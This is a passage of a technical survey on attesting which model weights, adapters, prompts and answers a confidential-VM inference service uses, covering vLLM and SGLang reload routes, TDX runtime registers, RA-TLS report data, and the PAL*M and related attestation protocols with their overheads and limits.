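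The request that loads an adapter also contains settings. For some mixture-of-experts models, which divide their layers into many sub-networks, the caller specifies how the adapter file arranges its weights. vLLM does not check this setting, and a wrong value produces garbage output without an error. The log entry therefore needs to include the loading settings as well as the file's digest.

Whole models can change nearly as easily. vLLM (2025) reported that a full reload takes 30 to more than 100 seconds and introduced a "sleep mode" that it measured as 18 to 200 times faster. At level 1, sleep mode moves the weights to the computer's main memory. At level 2, it discards them, and the same process can then load new weights in place. vLLM's *Sleep Mode* recommends level 2 for switching to a different model.

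An agent that logs an unload whenever the sleep command returns may record an unload that didn't happen. *llmux 0.2.0*, the documentation of a small tool for switching between vLLM models, reports that from vLLM version 0.14 the weights stayed in GPU memory at either sleep level. The tool has a `--validate` option to catch such faults, and a measuring agent would need a similar check before logging an unload.

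SGLang, another inference server, can restart without reading the weights from disk. According to LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), a separate program, the Weight Cache Daemon, keeps the weights in GPU memory, and a restarted server process attaches to them. For the model Ling-2.6-1T, this cut weight loading from about 495 seconds to 0.63 seconds. IMA would not detect any file being opened when the new process attaches.

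The table shows where a measuring hook has to run for each route.

| Route | Source of the weights | Place for the hook |
|---|---|---|
| Request to load an adapter | Path named in the request | In the server, between reading the bytes and activating the adapter |
| Resolver plugin | Directory or remote repository | In the same function, after the plugin returns |
| Reload after level 2 sleep | Files that the server reads again | In the reload function |
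| Attachment to cached weights | GPU memory | In the daemon at the first load, and in the server when it attaches |

Adding a hook to the server means maintaining a modified version, which verifiers then have to inspect. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open models from confidential VMs, avoids this by having the kernel check the weights disk with dm-verity, so it can run vLLM unmodified. But that check covers only the disk and doesn't record which model the server is using.

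Large services are harder to verify because they can run many workers. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes how the company's Dynamo software loads adapters into separate worker processes and routes requests among them. If the workers run in different guests, each guest has its own registers, so a customer needs evidence from the guest that answered. Even within one guest, each request names either the base model or an adapter, so a complete, accurate log shows which models could have produced an answer but not which one did.

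### Several writers, one register

The agent shares RTMR3 with every root process and, on some platforms, with containers. In the Confidential Containers configuration shown in *Runtime Attestation*, one setting selects the register for the whole event log. Two model servers in the same guest would therefore share that register, and one could post an `unload` event that names the other's model. The verifier can detect this only if the platform adds the sender's identity to the hashed entry.

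One remedy is to give fewer programs and people write access. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a guide to serving encrypted models in confidential VMs, disables SSH and interactive login in the guest. *Vordr* (Koirala, Vuong et al., 2026) goes further by giving a program in an SGX enclave sole administrative control of the guest. Neither the guest's owner nor the cloud provider can then change the guest directly, but the owner can still install updates that appear in IMA's log. Customers have to trust the enclave's code instead of the owner's administrators.

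A virtual TPM makes another remedy possible, because software can give it more registers than TDX has. *SEED* (Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, 2026) builds the program that starts containers into a modified Linux kernel. IMA tags each file with the identity of the container that loads it and extends a separate chain of PCRs for that container. A customer of one model server then doesn't need the other server's log. However, every verifier has to accept the modified kernel. The design also assumes that no hostile process runs inside the guest, so it separates records better than it protects them from an intruder.

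### Long logs and fresh starts

If a service replaces an adapter once a minute, it adds 1,440 lines a day to the log, or 129,600 in 90 days. At about 150 bytes each, those lines take up about 20 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can replay them in less than a second. Storing them is harder than replaying them, because a new verifier needs every line since the guest started.

Linux has the same difficulty once it trims IMA's log. In *IMA event log trimming*, Bottomley (2025) argued for trimming the log exactly at the point that a quote covers, because he thought a log split between two places was more prone to error.

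Koirala and colleagues fetch only the records added since the last check and report monitoring up to 60.8 times faster than with earlier methods. Their paper is a preprint that the security conference ACM CCS rejected, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

A restart removes the storage problem and also erases the evidence. An operator could serve B all month, then build a new guest with A the day before an audit. RTMR3 would start from zero and show only A. A start-up key in the report data exposes the rebuild only if the auditor also has quotes from earlier in the month. Even then, no register covers the time between the old guest's last quote and the new guest's start.

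### What the GPU's evidence adds

The registers of a TPM or TDX guest cover bytes that software hashed in the computer's main memory. To run a large model, the server copies the weights to a GPU, which has its own firmware and memory. On an ordinary GPU, the host could read or alter the weights there.

According to Edgeless Systems, NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with confidential computing features. It has dedicated circuits to encrypt traffic on the PCIe link to the main processor (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a confidential VM with such a GPU as effectively two nested protected environments.

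The GPU needs its own attestation. In Edgeless Systems' design, the guest's operating system resets the GPU, requests signed evidence from it and sends that to NVIDIA's verification service. Programs can use the GPU only after the evidence passes. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists the GPU's contributions as attestation, a secure session with the guest and protection of its memory. The evidence identifies the device, its firmware and its mode of operation, but contains no digest of a model. It gives the customer reason to believe that the host cannot replace the weights after the guest has sent them, but the server and driver inside the guest still determine which weights are sent.

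Tinfoil uses dm-verity, which supports the claim that the kernel returned only approved bytes from one disk. Tinfoil describes its system more broadly, as a cryptographic guarantee that it serves a specific set of weights, but notes that dm-verity is "out of the path" once the model is in GPU memory. The disk check is good evidence of which weights are served if the measured server cannot load weights from anywhere else. If the server also accepted adapters over the network, they could change the model without changing the disk's root hash. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code and a malicious guest image among the threats its design does not protect against.

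A hash of the GPU's memory would be hard to interpret. LMSYS says SGLang transforms quantized weights after reading them, so the cached bytes probably differ from the publisher's files. A verifier would need a reference value for each server version, precision setting and division of the model among GPUs. Large models are also split across many devices, and O'Gara and colleagues list attesting AI workloads across several GPUs and machines as an open research question.

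### Ways to handle a change

| Method | Lost flexibility | Added trust |
|---|---|---|
| Record each load, unload and setting | Little, but every loading route needs a hook | The agent and server record every change correctly |
| Refuse changes after a separator event | No new model, adapter or tool until the next start | Measured software enforces the refusal |
| Restart the guest for each change | Downtime, or spare machines | The guest must also refuse changes between restarts |
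| Take a fresh quote after each change | Customers must check again | The agent, plus a way for customers to learn of the change |

Refusing changes is simplest when the operator knows the adapters in advance. vLLM can load several adapters at start-up, before the separator event. Its commands for adding adapters later work only if the variable `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING` is set to True, so a verifier can check for that setting in a measured configuration file. Tinfoil also refuses changes, by fixing the weights disk at boot. In its tests, this made loading from a fast disk about 80 per cent slower but did not slow the model afterwards.

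Restarting the guest for each change gives the clearest evidence, because each guest's log then describes one configuration. LMSYS reports a start-up time of 8.8 minutes for Ling-2.6-1T without its cache. A service that restarted to change that model 20 times a day would be offline for almost three hours a day, plus the time to boot each guest. Cached weights don't help, because a new guest cannot take over the old one's protected memory. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* recommends preparing a second group of machines and switching to it when it is ready, which requires spare hardware. Approval can take longer than the restart. Under NVIDIA's guide, a changed inference server or policy-relevant setting produces new measurements, which someone must approve before the key service releases production keys.

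A fresh quote shows the log only up to that moment. The server could change a second later, and the customer has to know when to ask for a new quote. After each change, the agent could create a new network key and close old connections, so that customers must check a new quote before they reconnect. On SEV-SNP, the agent can put a digest of the current configuration in the report data instead.

None of these methods detects an intruder who bypasses the agent. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, EVOLVE, addresses this for a single request. At compile time, a tool reroutes indirect function calls and non-stack memory writes through a monitor in the guest's firmware. The monitor sets a flag to 1 and changes it to 0 if any code other than the requested model's tries to write the output. It then ties the input, output and flag to a hardware report. With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07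 times as long for a decision tree and 2.13 times as long for a simple neural network. The prototype runs programs directly on the firmware, without a full Linux system, and its monitor would not detect a GPU's writes to its own memory.

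## Recording prompts and answers in the report itself (2018–2026)

EVOLVE ties the input and output of one request to a hardware report without changing the runtime registers. Prompts and answers usually belong in the report because a runtime register accumulates entries from all users until the guest shuts down.

### What happens if every prompt goes into a register

A measuring agent in a TDX guest could write one log line per request, containing the digests of the prompt and the answer, and extend RTMR3 with it. A service that answers 10 requests a second would add 864,000 lines a day. At 150 bytes per line, the log would grow by about 130 megabytes a day and reach almost 12 gigabytes after 90 days. IMA's log soon stops growing on a dedicated server, but this one would keep growing with every request. A customer who wanted to check one conversation would have to download and replay the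 whole log.

The customer also receives digests of everyone else's prompts. Even if random strings keep the short prompts from being guessed, the customer can see from the log how many requests the service handled and in what order. If a user asks the operator to delete a conversation, the operator can delete the text but has to keep the digest, or nobody can replay the log. Losing a single line also spoils the evidence for the weights, and this service logs 864,000 lines a day.

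The register has the advantage that the operator cannot drop an entry unnoticed. An operator who needs such a record can collect each hour's digests in a Merkle tree and extend the register with the root, which adds 24 entries a day. A customer then needs the list of roots and at most 16 digests that connect their request to one of them. A system prompt changes rarely, so an ordinary register entry still suits it.

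### A field that starts empty

Guest software supplies 64 new bytes of report data for each report, without changing any register. Linux kernel documentation's *configfs-tsm-report* (2023) advises including a nonce but notes that the kernel does not restrict the content.

In 2018, researchers at Intel described how to use this field to tie a network connection to an SGX enclave. Their method, RA-TLS, builds on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The same steps work in a confidential VM:

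1. The server creates a key pair in protected memory and never releases the private key.
2. It puts a hash of the public key in report data and requests a quote.
3. It makes a certificate for the public key, signs it with the matching private key, and puts the quote in an extra field of the certificate.
4. When a customer connects, the TLS handshake proves that the other end holds the private key.
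5. The customer takes the quote from the certificate, checks its signature and measurements, and compares report data with the hash of the public key.

The customer doesn't need a certificate authority, because the quote authenticates the key. The quote can be hours old, since each handshake shows that the server still holds the key. But an old quote contains old register values, so a customer who wants to know about a recently loaded adapter still has to send a nonce.

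This method, which the private LoRA service also used, protects against an operator who forwards quote requests to an honest machine, because the machine that answers the prompts lacks the honest machine's private key. Clients can also use the method to identify themselves to servers. In enclaive's *Attestation*, each application creates an attestation for its own self-signed certificate and presents the certificate to the server that holds its secrets.

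TLS can assure a customer that an answer came from the server, but a TLS transcript does not prove this to an auditor. Both ends of a connection hold the same session keys, so the customer could have invented the transcript. An auditor needs a signature that covers the answer.

### Building the digest

A service can add more items to the hashed input. Each one stops a different attack:

1. **Nonce (n).** The customer chooses 32 random bytes. Without them, the operator could send a report saved from an earlier day.
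2. **TLS key (k).** The hash of the server's public key stops the operator from attaching another machine's report to this connection.
3. **Manifest (m).** The runtime log may list several models that the guest has loaded. The digest of one artifact manifest identifies the weights, prompt template and settings behind this answer, so the operator cannot later attribute it to a better model.
4. **Prompt (p).** This stops anyone between the customer and the server from shortening or rewording the prompt, and stops the operator from presenting the answer as a reply to a different question.
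5. **Answer (a).** This stops the operator or the customer from editing the answer afterwards.
6. **Event log (e).** Replay protects the digests in a log but often not the labels. A hash of the whole log, which the server computes from its copy in protected memory, also stops later changes to the labels.

These items are too long for the field, so the server hashes them together:

D = SHA-512(t ‖ n ‖ k ‖ m ‖ p ‖ a ‖ e)

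Here t is the digest of the format's name. It stops anyone from presenting a value built for another purpose as evidence about an answer. Every item is exactly 32 bytes long, so nobody can shift bytes from one item to the next, as the joined fields in dstack's log format allow. The input is 224 bytes and the result is 64 bytes, which fills report data exactly. In Python:

```
def h(data): return hashlib.sha256(data).digest()

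assert len(nonce) == len(salt_p) == len(salt_a) == 32
items = [h(b"example.org/answer/1"), nonce, h(tls_public_key), h(manifest),
         h(salt_p + prompt), h(salt_a + answer), h(event_log)]
report_data = hashlib.sha512(b"".join(items)).digest()
```

The two salts are random strings that the server sends only to the customer, so that an auditor who receives the list cannot guess a one-word answer.

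The report contains only D, so the server must send the seven items with it. The verifier hashes them, compares the result with report data, and then checks each one. If any item is missing, the verifier can't check any of them. The customer and server must also hash the same bytes. The simplest choice is the request body as the customer sent it, because the server may later wrap the prompt in a template that the customer never sees. The manifest covers the template.

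A customer needs evidence before sending a confidential prompt, when p and a don't exist yet. The service therefore needs to issue two reports, one containing n, k, m and e at the start of the connection, and one containing all the items after the last word of the answer. The reports should use different format names so that the operator cannot pass off the first as the second.

Even the full digest leaves out the machine's location. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), standard attestation does not show whether a machine is in a data centre whose operator has little incentive to tamper with it. dstack on Google Cloud gives partial evidence of location by linking two reports. In Phala's *attestation integration*, the verifier checks a quote from the virtual TPM against Google's certificates and confirms that this quote's free field contains the SHA-256 hash of the TDX quote.

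This link runs in only one direction, so an attacker could rent a machine from Google and have its virtual TPM sign the hash of a TDX quote produced elsewhere. Phala's verifier also replays the virtual TPM's log, which should expose the attack if the software measured in that log is known to submit only quotes from its own machine.

### PAL\*M: proofs of single answers and chat sessions

Chantasantitam and colleagues built PAL\*M partly to hash training data in any order, but it also produces evidence about a finished model's answers. They implemented it on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

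For one inference, PAL\*M measures the query q, the model M, the tokenizer (which converts text into the numbers a model reads) and the response r. The GPU adds a signed token that describes its firmware and configuration. The evidence supports the claim

r = M(tokenizer(q))

For a chat session, PAL\*M also measures the history H, the list of all queries and responses so far. If H′ is the history without the latest pair, the claim becomes

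r = M(tokenizer(H′ ‖ q))

Earlier messages can steer a model, so without a digest of the history, somebody could coax one into a strange answer over 20 messages and present it as the model's reply to a single innocent question.

Neither definition has a separate entry for a system prompt or for settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The evidence covers a system prompt only if the measuring program includes it in the query or history, and it covers the settings only if the measured guest image fixes them.

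The protocol has these steps:

1. The host starts the guest, and the TDX module measures its image. The guest and the GPU agree on encryption keys.
2. A customer, or whoever else wants the proof, sends the operation, a challenge and the inputs. The host saves them to disk.
3. The guest copies the inputs into protected memory and measures them there.
4. The guest runs the model on the GPU and measures the output.
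5. The guest fills report data with the operation, the challenge and the digests, and obtains a quote in the usual way.
6. The customer receives the quote and, unless it is confidential, the output, and can pass both to any number of verifiers.

Chantasantitam and colleagues describe report data as a concatenation of the operation, the challenge and the digests. This does not fit in the field, because the four SHA-256 digests for one inference alone take 128 bytes, twice the field's size. An implementation has to hash the concatenation, as in the formula for D, and send the list separately.

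The choice of challenge depends on the operation. A regulator who examines a training run months later cannot have sent a nonce, so the researchers suggest a timestamp. For inference they prefer a nonce, which the verifier could publish with an expiry time, to stop the operator from running a prompt repeatedly and showing only the best answer. The operator can still retry until the nonce expires, unless the guest refuses to use a nonce twice. If the nonce lasts a minute and an answer takes four seconds, the operator has 15 attempts.

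The researchers also suggest accepting only session proofs, so that the verifier sees the earlier answers. But an operator can open a new session for each attempt.

### What PAL\*M costs

The test guest had 32 virtual processors and 128 gigabytes of memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran each operation five times with and without PAL\*M, using TDX in both cases, and report an overhead below 11 per cent for common operations. They divide the extra time by the total time with PAL\*M. The last column of the table shows the extra time as a percentage of the time without PAL\*M, which is closer to what most readers mean by overhead.

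| Operation | Time without PAL\*M | Time with PAL\*M | Share of total time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.014% | 0.01% |
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.61% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.40% | 1.4% |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 773.84 s | 812.92 s | 4.81% | 5.1% |
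| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on the MMLU exam, data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 11.24% | 12.6% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 11.39% | 12.8% |
| Proof for one prompt, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 66.43% | 198% |
| Preprocessing a dataset on disk | 236.12 s | 378.62 s | 37.64% | 60% |
| Computing statistics of a dataset on disk | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 42.50% | 74% |

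The claim of less than 11 per cent is roughly right for the operations the researchers call common, though the MMLU test and the chat session slightly exceed that figure. The claim leaves out single-prompt proofs, which took 46 to 66 per cent of the total time across three models.

Nearly all of that overhead comes from hashing the weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, a 15-gigabyte model, measurement took 27.17 seconds for one prompt and 28.25 seconds for the whole 50-prompt session, so a session spreads the hashing time over all its prompts. At this speed, about half a gigabyte a second, a 400-gigabyte model would take over 12 minutes per proof. A practical service therefore has to hash the weights once at start-up and keep the digest.

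The two dataset operations are slow for another reason. Adding a record to the multiset hash takes about 2.5 milliseconds, which hardly matters in fine-tuning, where each record takes 197 to 376 milliseconds, but preprocessing takes only about 4. With the same datasets in memory, the overhead fell below half a per cent. An operator needs to produce the dataset proofs only once and can reuse them for every later training run. An elliptic-curve variant of the hash cut the measuring time by 47 per cent, but its running time depends on the data, so it is unsafe for private datasets.

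### The formal check

Chantasantitam and colleagues also modelled the protocol in the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols. The modelled attacker controls the network, the disk and the host, and can read, replace or replay any message that passes through them.

The researchers used Tamarin to check six goals. The secret keys must stay secret, and an accepted quote must come from a guest that started from the reported image. The quoting enclave must have signed the quote, and only after checking the authentication code. The output must be the result of running the stated operation on the stated inputs, and the guest must have loaded those inputs into protected memory. The researchers checked four versions of the protocol, with data in memory or on disk and with public or private outputs, and Tamarin verified each in under 90 seconds. They proved one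 property of the multiset hash by hand and gave it to Tamarin as an assumption.

The check establishes that the messages fit together securely, but it provides little assurance about the software, because the model assumes that the guest, the TDX module and the quoting enclave behave correctly. The rule for running an operation always outputs the correct result, so a bug in the inference server that returned a cached answer could not appear in the model. The researchers also excluded physical attacks and side channels.

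### Separate statements for the model, the input and the answer

Duddu, who also worked on PAL\*M, and He take a different approach in the September 2026 paper *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. Several parties submit private data to one model, and the protected environment signs a chain of short statements instead of one combined digest:

1. The **model statement** contains the digest of the weights.
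2. An **input statement** contains the digest of one party's private input.
3. The **inference statement** contains a hash of the system prompt, the model statement, the input statements and the output.

Each statement also includes a nonce and a label for its type. Changing the model or an input invalidates the inference statement, because its hash includes the earlier statements. A second model can then check whether the output leaks private data, and a third can rewrite it if it does. Each of these steps adds its own signed statement, so a party that receives a rewritten answer can trace it back to the original model.

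With the chain, a verifier can check the model statement once and reuse the result for every answer, and the operator can show an auditor which model ran without disclosing the digests of anyone's prompts. PAL\*M's single digest keeps the evidence for one answer in one place, but the verifier needs the full list each time. The chain has more signatures to check, and a verifier that checks them all but does not compare the links could accept an answer from one model alongside a statement about another.

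Duddu and He reduce the number of hardware reports in two ways. One is to batch answers. With four parties A, B, C and D, the environment hashes each party's question and output into a leaf (L) and requests one report over

root = H(H(L_A ‖ L_B) ‖ H(L_C ‖ L_D))

Party C receives L_D and H(L_A ‖ L_B), recomputes the root from its own leaf and compares it with the root in the report. For a batch of 1,000 answers, each party needs at most 10 extra digests, but the first answers have to wait for the last.

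The other way is to use their signing key, which the hardware attests to only once. In tests with two to six parties, hardware attestation took 6.1 to 10.9 milliseconds per party, and using the signing key took 0.42 to 0.62 milliseconds.

### One quote per answer or one per session

Obtaining the TDX quote and the GPU's token took 0.71 to 1.01 seconds in PAL\*M's inference tests and up to 1.58 seconds in its other tests. The quote is probably a small part of this, since the dstack engineers measured about 24 milliseconds for theirs. PAL\*M's times also include NVIDIA's remote service checking the GPU's evidence, so the millisecond figures from Duddu and He are not directly comparable, even though both teams used the same processor and GPU models.

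The 50 prompts in the chat session took 227 seconds, or about 4.5 seconds each. One attestation took 0.92 seconds, so a fresh one for every answer would add about 20 per cent to the time per prompt. One attestation for the whole session adds 0.4 per cent to the total time.

To attest once per session, the server puts the hash of a signing key in report data at the start. It then signs a record for each answer, with the digests of the manifest, the prompt and the answer. Each record should also contain the hash of the previous one:

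c₁ = H(c₀ ‖ p₁ ‖ a₁)

c₂ = H(c₁ ‖ p₂ ‖ a₂)

where c₀ is the session's nonce. This is the extend rule again, but each session has its own chain, which contains no other user's digests and which the operator can delete with the session. A customer who keeps the transcript can recompute the chain and detect a missing or reordered message. The chain is in ordinary guest memory, so an intruder in the guest could rewrite it.

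The saving makes the evidence less current, because the quote shows the registers as they were at the start of the session. If the operator loads another model ten minutes later, customers depend on the server to report it in the signed records. An intruder who steals the signing key can also sign invented answers on any computer until customers stop accepting the old quote. The server can limit both problems by replacing the key and the quote after every change of model and at fixed intervals.

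A quote per answer suits systems that make a few important decisions. The agency in Bicakci's design could easily spend a second on each grant proposal. A second per message would be too slow for a chatbot, but a signature per message would be fast enough.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) also attests once and then uses a signing key, but it signs hashes of programs instead of answers. A kernel module in the guest submits the reports of the virtual machine and its NVIDIA H200 GPU to an attestation service. The service returns a signing key, which the module uses to sign a hash of the running AI application. The service then releases the decryption keys for the data and model. With Llama-3.1-8B, this added no measurable overhead compared with an ordinary confidential VM.

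Confidential mode itself added far more overhead in this test. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine and GPU, the throughput overhead was 62.8 per cent with single requests and 35.0 per cent with batches of 64. PAL\*M's percentages exclude this overhead because its baseline already ran under TDX. Duddu and He cite benchmarks that put the overhead below 7 per cent, so it evidently varies widely with the model, software and load.

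### Who filled in the field

An operator with a root shell in the guest can fake evidence that an approved model called an applicant eligible. The operator computes D from the auditor's nonce, the approved manifest, the real prompt and an invented answer, using the Python code above, then writes it to `inblob` and receives a genuine quote. Every item matches, although the model never ran. The hardware signs whatever 64 bytes it receives, so its signature proves only that some software in this guest submitted them.

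Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can often use `kubectl exec` to enter a confidential VM and act as root there. In their design, the administrator still cannot obtain the application's keys, because a service releases them only to a program whose hash matches a policy, and the VM's kernel blocks memory dumps.

On SEV-SNP, the privilege level in the report shows which level a request came from, but not which program. Ishikura, Chikara and colleagues proposed a more precise method in June 2026 at HAP '26, the *First Workshop on Holistic Architecture for Privacy in Clouds, Edges, and IoT*. They start from a guest with a virtual TPM, Linux IMA and a hardware quote. A verifier can check the guest's boot and quote but cannot tell which program constructed the report data, and nothing ties that program's key to the boot measurements.

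Their remedy is a "pseudo-CA", a small certificate authority inside the guest's kernel. It certifies the key of the agent that builds reports. The evidence then works as follows:

1. The guest collects a bundle E with the nonce, the boot parameters, the public keys of the pseudo-CA and the agent, the certifications and signatures, IMA's list, the PCR values and the launch measurement.
2. It computes D = H(E), puts D in report data and requests a hardware report.
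3. The verifier recomputes D from the bundle and compares it with the report.
4. The verifier can then follow the chain from the hardware to the kernel, from the kernel to the agent's key, and from that key to the statement.

The operator with the root shell can still request a quote over any 64 bytes, but should not be able to produce a bundle in which the kernel certifies the shell as the reporting agent. This holds only if root cannot alter the kernel, for example by loading a module, or read the agent's key from memory. The scheme identifies the program that made the statement, but the verifier still has to judge whether that program's statements are accurate.

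Report data therefore needs support from the other measurements. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, warn that an adversary can manipulate attestations that cover only a few components, and build theirs in layers. For a signed answer, the verifier has to settle these questions:

| Question | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Did the guest start from known firmware and a known kernel? | Launch digest and boot registers |
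| Which program builds the report data? | A launch field that fixes the container image, or a runtime register entry made before the first request |
| Can any other program request a report or read the signing key? | The measured image and its settings: no remote login, no debug mode, no privileged containers |
| Which models could have answered? | The replayed log behind the runtime register |
| Does the server hash the text that it actually processed? | The source code of the measured server |

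Someone has to read the code to answer the last question. A server that shortens a long conversation before passing it to the model, but hashes the full history, would produce valid signatures for a false claim. The customer could not detect this from a single request, because the digest would match the transcript on their own computer.
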